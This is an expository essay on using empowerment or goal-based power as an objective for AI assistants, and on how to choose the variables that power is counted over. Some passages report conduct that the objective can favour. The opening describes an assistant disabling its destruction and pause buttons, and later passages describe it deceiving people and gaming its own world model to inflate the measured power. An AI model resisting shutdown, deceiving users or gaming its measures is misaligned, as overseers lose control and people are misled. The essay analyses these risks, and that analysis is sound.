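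In the third, the assistant usually disables a button that would destroy it but leaves its pause button working, since a paused assistant can help again later. The proof mistakenly uses power in bits where the formula needs 2 raised to that number. In the numerical example, the assistant's help adds ten bits of power, and it leaves the pause button working if the chance of someone pressing it is below about 1 in 11 at each step. With the units corrected and the aggregation parameters set to 1, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A very helpful assistant would therefore disable its pause button at a much lower chance of being paused than the printed result suggests.

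Heitzig and Potham also prove that, for a single choice, goal-based power is at least as large as capacity if every outcome is a goal, $\zeta=1$ and the person always takes the best action. They conjecture a similar bound for sequences of choices. Such a bound doesn't ensure that the two measures rank situations in the same order. *Goal Revelation* compared them in 1,000 random worlds with 50 situations each, again with every outcome as a goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, which means the measures ordered about 79% of pairs of situations the same way. Those worlds contained nothing irrelevant to the person's goals, so agreement would probably be lower in a house full of sensors.

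Heitzig and Potham do not prove the remaining predictions in the 2026 paper, which reports no experiments. They expect the assistant to follow social norms, to divide resources fairly in most cases, and to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks the person very unlikely to use them. They also think it might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

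### What the person knows and what the person is led to believe

Goals are sets of world states, so a result can count even if the person never perceives it. A phone line that lets someone choose a distant relative's treatment adds to the caller's power if the relative's recovery is one of the possible goals, even if the caller never hears the result. If the goals are a lamp being red and the same lamp being green, a person who can reliably set the colour has one bit of power, however badly they see it.

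What the person knows beforehand still matters, because it affects which action they choose. If the list includes all eight arrangements of the sealed cabinet and the person doesn't know which button does what, the cabinet gives $\log_2(8\times\frac1{64})=-3$ bits, against two bits for the four open rooms, so the assistant opens the rooms. Labels on the buttons would raise the cabinet to three bits, although the person would still see only a closed door. Whether that higher score is a mistake depends on whether anyone cares about the arrangement, which whoever writes the list has to decide.

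The 2026 behaviour model takes the world state as its input. A designer can represent ignorance by making the person act the same way in all states they can't tell apart, but the designer has to know which states those are. The state also has to include the person's memories if these affect the choice. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham list information constraints as one of several reasons why people fall short of the best possible attainment, but don't model them separately.

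A supplement to the 2025 paper goes further, giving equations in which people act on a record of their past observations and update their beliefs. But these equations also average attainment over the states that the person considers possible. Under the equations as written, someone who starts out wrongly convinced that a door is unlocked could count as able to go through it. The 2026 paper leaves this version out.

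An assistant could also raise power by giving people false beliefs. The 2025 supplement has an example with two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4, and if both defect, with probability 1/6. If only one defects, that person is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. Someone who expects the other to defect therefore does better by cooperating. If the assistant leads both to expect defection, both cooperate, and each succeeds with probability 3/4 after expecting 1/3. With accurate beliefs, one would defect and the other would succeed with probability 1/3. Since the assistant gives most weight to the person with the least power, it prefers the deception.

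The example shows that the objective can favour deception in a game built for the purpose. The 2026 paper lists such manipulation among the expected behaviours, without formal analysis. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any difference between people's beliefs about each other's behaviour and the assistant's predictions of it. This would discourage the lie in the example if the assistant can estimate people's beliefs, but it doesn't cover false beliefs about anything else.

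They add that it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total power. That defence depends on which goals are in the list of possible goals. Many people want not to be deceived, but the calculation can include this only if the model's states record what people believe and the list includes being correctly informed.

### Six desks or one office

Suppose a person can go home or to the office. With these two places as goals, the person has $\log_2 2=1$ bit. If the designer replaces the office on the list with its six desks, and the person can choose any of them, the person has $\log_2 7\approx2.81$ bits. If the designer lists both the office and its desks, the person has $\log_2 8=3$ bits.

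The longer list can change what the assistant does. Suppose the person is at home, and the assistant can clear the way either to the office or to the houses of two friends. If each place counts as one goal, clearing the way to the office gives one bit and clearing the way to the friends gives $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, so the assistant chooses the friends. If the desks count separately, the office option gives 2.81 bits, and the assistant chooses it instead. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham warn of distortion because "some goals are individuated in much more variations than others". The axioms can't prevent this, since they require the measure to treat all listed goals alike.

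With capacity, a finer description of the outcome can raise the figure but never lower it. Goal-based power can move either way. If the office assigns desks at random, each desk has an attainment probability of 1/6, and the person's power is

$$\log_2\left(1^2+6\times\left(\tfrac16\right)^2\right)\approx0.22\text{ bits}.$$

The person can still go to the office whenever they like and may not care where they sit. The capacity would be one bit whether the record showed the desk or only the building.

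An obvious repair, which Heitzig and Potham mention, is to replace the plain sum with an average over goals, weighted by how likely the person is to have each one. If each desk gets a sixth of the office's weight and the person can choose where to sit, power returns to one bit. With random desks it falls to 0.04 bits, because the exponent still lowers power when the desk is uncertain. Someone also has to set the office's total weight before dividing it among the desks, as with the rewards in the theorem of Myers and colleagues.

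Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up lists of goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would avoid collecting data about the individual. In the one simulation they report, from 2025, the designers chose the goals directly, with one for each open cell where the simulated person might want to stand. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped out of the way. With this list, power again measured freedom of movement, which suited the simulated person because their actual goal was to reach a cell.

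### A goal for every state

To avoid a separate list, the appendix proposes a canonical set of goals, one that follows automatically from the assistant's model of the world. Each state becomes a goal of its own. If no two routes lead to the same state and people pursue a distant state one step at a time, power follows from a simple recursion:

$$2^{I(s)}=1+\gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}P(s'\,|\,s,\text{ person aims for }s')^{\zeta}\;2^{I(s')}.$$

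The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already reached. Each possible next state adds its own total, reduced if the person can't reach it reliably. The designer can no longer list six desks beside a single home, unless the model already describes the office in more detail than the home.

That exception is hard to avoid, because someone or something has to decide how much detail the model contains. Put the person in a hallway from which they can reach home or the office for certain, and set $\gamma=1$ and $\zeta=2$:

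| How the model describes the office | $2^{I}$ | Power |
|---|---|---|
| one state | $1+1+1=3$ | 1.58 bits |
| an entrance, then a choice of six desks | $1+1+(1+6)=9$ | 3.17 bits |
| one light that is on or off at random | $1+1+2\times\frac14=2.5$ | 1.32 bits |
| ten such lights | $1+1+\frac{1}{1024}\approx2.00$ | 1.00 bit |

The figure rises with details that the person controls and falls with details that they don't. With ten random lights, the office has 1,024 possible states, and someone who wanted one particular pattern would almost never get it. Going to the office then adds almost nothing to the person's power. If an assistant could open either the office or a broom cupboard, and its model recorded the cupboard as a single state, it would open the cupboard.

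Heitzig and Potham rejected single-state goals for complex environments in 2025 because they "would not behave well under world model refinements". The 2026 appendix offers such goals as an alternative without addressing that objection, although the paper's conclusion warns that the level of detail and the choice of goals could both produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. *Goal Revelation*, which Heitzig co-wrote, adds that an assistant maximizing goal-based power can exploit the choice of goals. If the goals come from the model's states and the assistant also learns the model, it could raise its estimate of people's power without giving them any more, by drawing finer distinctions where they have control and ignoring differences where they don't.

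## Is there a principled way to choose the human's variables?

If an assistant can raise its estimate of a person's power by changing which distinctions it counts, its designer needs a rule for choosing those distinctions beforehand. Three tests help in judging such a rule. The first is whether it requires much knowledge of the person's goals, which would defeat the purpose of using empowerment. The second is whether it fixes the ranking of the assistant's options or leaves open a bin width, a weight or a tie-break that could change the ranking. The third is whether anyone can estimate the chosen variables from data about real people.

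A rule can pass all three tests and still pick the wrong variables. For example, a rule that counts every difference the assistant's sensors record needs no goals, ranks any two options and has plenty of data. But an assistant following it connects the sealed cabinet and leaves the doors shut. So each rule also has to pick the right variables in cases like this.

### What the person can sense

The rule closest to the original definition of empowerment is to model the person's own senses. Psychologists measure discrimination thresholds, the smallest differences in brightness, pitch or temperature that someone reliably notices. A designer could use these thresholds to set the resolution of the human's variables, instead of using the assistant's finer record.

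Thresholds don't quite produce a partition. Suppose someone notices a difference of one degree but not of 0.6. Then 20.0 degrees feels the same as 20.6, and 20.6 feels the same as 21.2, but 20.0 and 21.2 feel different. No partition can put each of the first two pairs in the same class while keeping 20.0 and 21.2 in different ones. Treating perception as a noisy channel avoids this problem. If the person calls 20.0 "cool", 21.2 "warm" and 20.6 either one at random, their control over the temperature has a capacity of one bit, because there are two answers and 20.0 and 21.2 produce them without error. An experimenter can measure such error rates along with the thresholds.

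Trendafilov and Polani's model of arm movement shows why the measurements would matter. The simulated arm covers 16 centimetres in a fifth of a second, and faster or more forceful movement adds noise, so empowerment is highest when the arm is at rest. They compared four ways of speeding up and slowing down. Average empowerment ran from 0.82 to 0.94 bits, and the best two differed by only 0.01 bits. But the noise levels were hypothetical, and other values could easily reverse a difference that small.

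A laboratory threshold also assumes that the person is paying attention. Someone who can tell two lamps apart in an experiment may never look at them at home. The threshold also leaves out instruments, such as a thermometer that shows a tenth of a degree the person can't feel. The designer has to decide whether these cases count as sensing, and how long the person gets to go and look. Once those choices are made, the rule ranks all options without any knowledge of goals, so it still ranks the picture frame with sixteen dull patterns above the phone line that could save a relative.

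### Sensors that evolve to raise empowerment

In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design an agent's senses instead of taking them as given. The agent lives on an infinite grid and can reach 41 cells in four steps. A source at the centre of the grid emits a signal that weakens with distance. The sensor has up to 20 sampling points within a square of 21 by 21 cells around the agent, and reports only which point receives the strongest signal. With at most 20 readings for 41 cells, the sensor must give the same reading for some cells, so choosing where to put the points amounts to choosing a partition of the cells.

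Each run started with five random layouts. In every generation, each layout produced five offspring, which gained or lost sampling points at random, and the five fittest of the parents and offspring survived. A layout's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each sampling point. The team ran the procedure at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, and repeated it for starting positions from 0 to 20 cells away from the source.

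Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters of points that captured roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells on, the best sensors were arcs that captured only the direction of the source. The designers had not built in this switch. Arcs had also appeared in the populations closer to the source, but they gave less empowerment there than the clusters did.

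The experiment suggests how a drive for control might shape an animal's senses, but it is much less useful for choosing a person's variables because the outcome depends on the limits the designers set. A finer sensor never lowers capacity, so without a penalty or a maximum number of points, the sensor could become fine enough to distinguish all 41 cells. Klyubin and colleagues call the exact size of their penalty arbitrary.

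The method also doesn't always produce a single partition. In earlier runs near the source, repeated evolution produced different layouts with exactly the same empowerment, and which of an assistant's options came out better could depend on the layout used. Farther out, the layouts were stable, but the best one depends on where the agent starts. An assistant deciding whether to move someone from 5 cells from the source to 15 would have to compare the two places using different sensors.

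A search for the variables that give the most empowerment would also favour whatever is easiest to control. If a person had a thermostat with four settings and a board of seven toggles, and the search could choose a sensor with 20 readings, it would choose one that reads the board, because the board can produce all 20 readings and the thermostat only four.

In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues looked for relevant facts about an agent's surroundings. A robot dog tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The team sometimes put a book in front of the robot. Knowing whether the book was present raised the robot's empowerment, because the book changed how a tilt affected the distance reading. An assistant could search a person's home for similar facts, and it would find the ones that change the effects of the person's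 actions, whether or not the person cares about those effects.

Human senses did not evolve to pick out every difference worth controlling. Natural selection favoured reproduction in our ancestors' environments, where nothing depended on noticing a comparison sign in a program. Choosing the variables that evolution equipped us to perceive would also mean measuring the senses again, though with a better justification.

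### What the person's behaviour depends on

People act differently in situations they treat as different, so an assistant might infer a person's partition of states from their actions. It would merge any two states in which the person acts the same way, leaving the coarsest partition that still predicts what the person does.

Computer scientists study such mergers as state abstraction. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a decision problem with states, actions and rewards. Li, Walsh and Littman classified the main kinds of abstraction in 2006. In a follow-up, Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each kind preserves, from most to least:

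- the rewards and the probabilities of moving from state to state
- the value of every action under every way of behaving
- the value of every action under the best way of behaving
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

An agent that plans with the merged states will still find the best behaviour in the first four cases, but it may not in the last. Their example is a grid world described by two coordinates, a colour and a counter. An abstraction that preserves the best action and its value needs both coordinates. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but an agent that plans with only that coordinate behaves worse.

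For a person who always acts in their own best interest, a partition based on behaviour belongs to that last, unreliable kind. Suppose someone eats their dinner whether they love the dish or merely tolerate it. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so the partition merges the two dinners, and being able to choose between them adds nothing to the person's measured empowerment. Recording how much the person values each dinner would separate the two, but the rule was supposed to work without that knowledge.

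The partition also leaves out anything the person has never been able to act on. If the roof garden has been locked for as long as someone has lived in the building, their behaviour can't show what they would do if it were open. An assistant that relies on past behaviour has no reason to unlock it, however much the person would enjoy it. The partition can also include things that matter little to the person, such as puddles, because people walk around them.

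The rule also doesn't fix the ranking. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note that exact abstraction doesn't help when no two situations are exactly alike. They therefore study approximate versions, which need a tolerance that behaviour alone doesn't determine. If someone makes tea on 71% of wet mornings and 68% of dry ones, a strict rule would eventually separate the two kinds of morning, while a tolerance of five percentage points would merge them.

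Requiring only that the partition predict its own future, without regard to rewards or actions, doesn't avoid these problems. A single class containing every state meets that requirement perfectly, since the next state is always in the same class. Something outside the partition has to specify which differences between states to keep.

### What matters for a range of goals

A designer can state which goals people might have and how likely each one is, then keep the variables that matter for those goals. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops similar abstractions for artificial agents, with guarantees that hold for a distribution of tasks instead of a single one. For a person, the distribution of goals would have to come from surveys or from the behaviour of many people. This would help with the locked garden, because other people's use of gardens is evidence that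 this person might want to use one too.

When Walsh and colleagues combine several tasks, they keep every feature that is relevant to any of them. This is a sensible precaution for a handful of tasks, but with the goals of a million people, nearly every feature matters to someone, and the assistant is again counting almost the full state. A cut-off that drops features few people care about avoids this, but it fails people with unusual needs. Suppose 95% of office workers care only about getting to the office, and 5% also care which desk they get. If the assistant drops every feature that fewer than 10% of people care about, it ignores desks. It then treats a choice of desks the same as no choice, even for workers who need a particular desk.

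The prior also has to do more than select variables. If it includes both the office and the desk, empowerment counts a choice between two desks as equal to a choice between the office and home. Economists had the same problem when they tried to measure freedom.

### Counting options and weighting them

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) compare sets of options by how much freedom of choice they give, without using anyone's preferences. They propose three axioms:

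1. Any two sets with a single option give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two different options give more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank.

The axioms imply that the set with more options always gives more freedom. By the first axiom, $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$ give equal freedom. Adding $z$ to both shows that $\{x,z\}$ and $\{y,z\}$ do too, and replacing one option at a time in this way shows that all sets of the same size give equal freedom. By the second axiom, $\{x,y\}$ gives more freedom than $\{y\}$, so after adding $z$ to both, $\{x,y,z\}$ gives more than $\{y,z\}$, and so on for larger sets.

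When each action has only one possible result, empowerment ranks situations the same way, by the number of distinguishable outcomes. The three axioms therefore amount to an argument for empowerment, made 15 years before the measure existed. But Pattanaik and Xu saw their result more as a warning, and called counting options a "naive principle".

They illustrated the problem with a train, a blue car and a red car. By the first axiom, having only the train gives as much freedom as having only the blue car. If the red car is added to each, the third axiom implies that the train and the red car give no more freedom than the blue car and the red car. An assistant that records colour also rates the two pairs equally, at one bit each. If it records only the type of vehicle, the two cars give zero bits.

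According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), Sen faulted measures of freedom for neglecting preferences. Van Hees agrees that preferences affect how valuable someone's freedom is, but argues that they don't affect how much of it they have. The survey *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) also separates the extent of freedom from its value. Empowerment resembles a measure of extent, but an assistant's designer presumably wants to give people freedom that is valuable to them, so van Hees's defence of preference-free measures gives little support for using one here.

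The other response was to account for similarity. In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu grouped similar options and counted the smallest number of groups that covers the set. This works for the cars, but it ignores degrees of similarity. Van Hees notes that a blue train and a red bus therefore give as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

It is hard to account for degrees of similarity when ranking sets of options, because the ranking can depend on the order in which options are added. Suppose someone can go on holiday for one, two, three or four weeks, and that a new option adds more to a set the farther it is from the nearest option already there. The sets $\{1\}$ and $\{4\}$ tie. Adding three weeks helps $\{1\}$ more, so $\{1,3\}$ ranks above $\{3,4\}$. Two weeks is equally far from both of these sets, so after adding it $\{1,2,3\}$ still ranks above $\{2,3,4\}$. But by the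 same reasoning, adding two weeks first and three weeks second puts $\{2,3,4\}$ above $\{1,2,3\}$, which contradicts the first ranking. Van Hees proves similar contradictions for several other ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set.

Some economists instead measured how far apart the options are. Van Hees objects that someone allowed to express only the two most extreme political opinions would then be as free as someone who could also express the ones in between. The variance used by Du and colleagues has a worse problem, because adding an option can lower it. For the craft that can end up at −10 or 10, adding a third equally likely position at 0 lowers the variance from 100 to 66.7.

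Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from attributes instead of distances. An attribute is something that one or more options have in common, such as running on rails, and each attribute $A$ has a weight $\lambda_A$. The value of a set $S$ is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has:

$$v(S)=\sum_{A\cap S\neq\emptyset}\lambda_A.$$

Each attribute counts once, no matter how many options share it. Suppose being a train and being a car each have weight 1, and being red and being blue each have weight 0.1. The train and the red car are together worth $1+1+0.1=2.1$, while the red car and the blue car are together worth $1+0.1+0.1=1.2$. A partition is the special case in which every option has exactly one attribute and all attributes have the same weight. Choosing an outcome variable for empowerment therefore means giving some differences full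 weight and ignoring the rest.

The weights can also be interpreted as a prior over goals, so the economists' fix for counting reintroduces one. If the person wants exactly one attribute, and $\lambda_A$ is the probability that it is $A$, then $v(S)$ is the probability that the person can get what they want from $S$. For a single choice whose results are certain, Heitzig and Potham's measure is the logarithm of $v(S)$ if the attributes are the goals in their measure and every weight is 1.

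Estimating the weights is a large task. Nehring and Puppe point out in their handbook chapter *Diversity* that $n$ options have $2^n-1$ possible attributes, which is 1,023 for ten options. Asking people how different each pair of the ten options is would take at most 90 answers, but these are enough to estimate the weights only if the attributes overlap in simple ways, such as in a hierarchy like that of biological species.

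Another example in the chapter shows what pairwise comparisons can miss. Describe a room by four yes/no features, say heating, music, light and an open window, and let a person choose among four combinations:

| | Combinations on offer | Features the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0000, 0011, 1010, 0110 | all four |
| Second set | 0000, 0011, 1010, 1001 | all except music |

In both sets, every pair of combinations differs in exactly two features. If someone judges difference by the number of features that change, they will give the same answers about pairs for both sets, even though only the first set lets them turn on the music. A laboratory test of whether people notice the difference between two outcomes has the same limitation.

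### A fixed list or public discussion

If the weights depend on what people value, someone has to decide which values to include. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who both developed the capability approach, disagreed about how. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, but Sen declined to endorse a fixed list.

Nussbaum argued that a theory of justice has to say which freedoms matter, because some are trivial and others let people harm each other. She also thought that people's own wishes are an unreliable guide, because people who have long gone without something often stop wanting it. Sen shared that concern, but he objected to a single list that theorists fix for every purpose without public discussion, though not to lists in general. Nussbaum replied that her list was general and open to revision, and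 that each society should work out the details for itself.

Her argument is a good objection to rules based on behaviour. A list that included access to nature, as hers does in a broad sense, would give the assistant a reason to unlock the roof garden even if its user had stopped trying the door long ago. Including bodily health would also have protected the player in the dungeon game without the special rule that Guckelsberger and colleagues had to add.

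But a list like this names topics without defining variables. It doesn't specify how many levels of health to distinguish, or whether a choice of treatments matters more than a choice of games. Nussbaum also thought that plenty of one central capability can't make up for too little of another, so measuring the capabilities in bits and adding them up would go against the purpose of the list. The list could set minimum standards for an assistant, which would still need another way to choose between options that meet them.

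Sen's objection is stronger for an assistant than for a philosophical theory, because a company could build its list into a product used by millions of people, most of whom would never see the list. Public discussion would make such a list more legitimate, but the list would still describe people in general and could leave out an unusual need, such as one person's need for a particular desk.

### Rules that keep several partitions

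A designer who can't justify one partition might use several. Suppose an assistant can put together one of four film selections for someone's evening, but doesn't know whether the person cares about the exact title, the genre or the language. The table shows the person's empowerment in bits under each partition, and the lowest of the three values.

| Selection | Title | Genre | Language | Lowest |
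|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight westerns in English | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| four films in four genres and two languages | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| four westerns in four languages | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| two films in two genres, both in English | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The most cautious rule is to act only on comparisons that hold under every plausible partition. This rules out the two-film selection, because the selection with four genres scores higher in every column. The four-genre selection can score higher even if it doesn't include those two films, but it would have to include them if the comparison had to hold under every conceivable partition. The other three selections remain, since each is the best under one of the partitions. Under this rule, the assistant often has no answer, and someone still has to decide which partitions are plausible. If the assistant does nothing whenever the partitions disagree,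 the person gets no films, which is no better than any of the selections under any partition.

Economists have applied the same idea to preferences. Ryan describes rankings in which one set of options beats another only if every preference in some collection agrees. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, try to get a complete ranking by counting options. To compare two sets, they combine them and check which set contributes more options that count. One way to apply this rule is to count an option only if a reasonable person might consider it the best one available.

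This rule can rank sets of options in a circle. To adapt their example to transport, suppose that no reasonable person would take any of three buses if a train were available, but that otherwise every option is somebody's favourite. The three buses then beat a car and a bicycle by three to two, the car and bicycle beat the train by two to one, and the train beats the buses by one to zero. An assistant that followed this rule could keep exchanging one set for another forever. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of near-identical options. If some people prefer red cars and others prefer blue ones, a red car and a blue car both count in full.

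Taking the worst case gives an answer more often. For the films, the assistant would choose the selection with four genres, whose lowest value is one bit. But the rule is very sensitive to coarse partitions. Suppose the person might care only whether a film is long or short, and all four of these films are long. The lowest value is now zero for every selection, so the rule can't rank them. More generally, if one partition is coarser than all the others, it always gives the lowest value, so the assistant ignores the others and plans for a person who makes the fewest distinctions.

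One could instead minimize the largest possible loss, meaning the gap between a selection's score and the best score under the same partition. This rule again favors the selection with four genres, which is never more than one bit below the best, while each of the others can be two bits below. But a very fine partition can now determine the choice. If the first selection had 64 westerns instead of eight, it would score six bits by title, and the selection with four genres could be four bits below the best. The rule would then favor the westerns, even for someone who dislikes them.

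The assistant could also ask the person which partition applies. If the three partitions are equally likely, knowing the answer raises the person's empowerment by an average of two thirds of a bit, compared with always offering four genres. The gain is one bit if they care about titles or language and nothing if they care about genre. Asking would be well worth the trouble for a choice of home, but may not be for an evening's entertainment.

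Asking a person which variables matter to them is useful when they don't yet know which option they want, or when the answer will apply to many later choices. Otherwise, the assistant could just ask which film they want. Someone can know that they care about genre without knowing what they will be in the mood for on Friday. But their answer is still limited by what they know about the possibilities. They can't ask the assistant to track the roof garden if they don't know it exists, and they may not mention it if they gave up on it years ago. The assistant also chooses how to word the question and which possibilities to mention, so rewarding it for high empowerment gives it a reason to steer people towards variables on which they already score well.

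### How weak can the assumptions be?

There is a strong case that no choice of variables is neutral. Some partition reverses almost any ranking of two options, so a rule that ranks them favors some partitions over others. Even a rule based only on facts about the senses treats unnoticed differences as unimportant. Counting the full state isn't neutral either, because it gives the position of a dust particle as much weight as anything else.

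This doesn't mean the designer needs to know what the person wants. In the hallway example, the assistant can either open four rooms or connect a cabinet with eight arrangements. If each room has weight $r$ and each arrangement has weight $q$, opening the rooms is better whenever $4r>8q$, that is, whenever an arrangement matters less than half as much as a room. The designer can be confident that this holds for nearly anyone without knowing either weight.

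The wheelchair is a closer case. The user can reach four equally warm rooms from the hallway, or two places and four temperatures from the thermostat. If every place has weight $r$ and every temperature has weight $t$, the hallway is worth $4r+t$ and the thermostat $2r+4t$, so the hallway is better only if a temperature matters less than two thirds as much as a place. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it does, and the same person might answer differently in January and July. No weak assumption will settle this, so the assistant should probably ask.

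Assumptions about the structure of attributes can also reduce how much a designer has to find out. Nehring and Puppe suggest ruling out artificial attributes, such as weighing an odd number of grams, and keeping those that form intervals or combine simpler ones with "and". A room with four yes/no features has 16 possible states and so 65,535 possible attributes. Allowing only attributes that fix the values of some features and leave the others open reduces the number to 81. If the features also contribute independently, 12 numbers determine all the weights. A designer can make these assumptions without knowing whether the person prefers warmth or music, but they can be wrong. For example, someone who wants music only when the window is closed doesn't value the two features independently.

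The reply from weak assumptions therefore works for lopsided choices but not for close ones. The examples in this field don't show how often real assistants face each kind, because researchers construct them to make a point. The table compares the rules on the three tests and gives each rule's main error.

| Rule | Needs the person's goals? | Fixes the ranking? | Can one estimate it from data? | What it gets wrong |
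|---|---|---|---|---|
| count every recorded difference | no | yes | yes | near-identical outcomes count in full |
| use measured senses | no | yes, given a horizon and a model of attention | yes, by experiment | gives no weight to valued things the person can't perceive |
| evolve sensors for empowerment | no | no, because limits and ties remain | only with a model of the person's world | favours whatever is easiest to control |
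| keep what predicts behaviour | no | only with a tolerance | yes, by observation | misses what the person has never been able to act on |
| keep what matters under a prior over goals | a distribution of goals | only with a cut-off | partly, from other people | drops rare goals or keeps nearly everything |
| weight attributes | yes, through the weights | yes | difficult without further assumptions | inherits any error in the weights |
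| adopt a list of capabilities | a general view of what people need | no | partly, from surveys and public debate | may not fit the individual |
| require every plausible partition to agree | enough to say which partitions are plausible | often not | partly | leaves most trade-offs undecided |
| take the worst case | enough to say which partitions are plausible | usually, apart from ties | partly | lets the coarsest partition decide |
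| ask the person | the person supplies them | for options the person understands | yes, at a cost in time | misses what they don't know about or have given up on |
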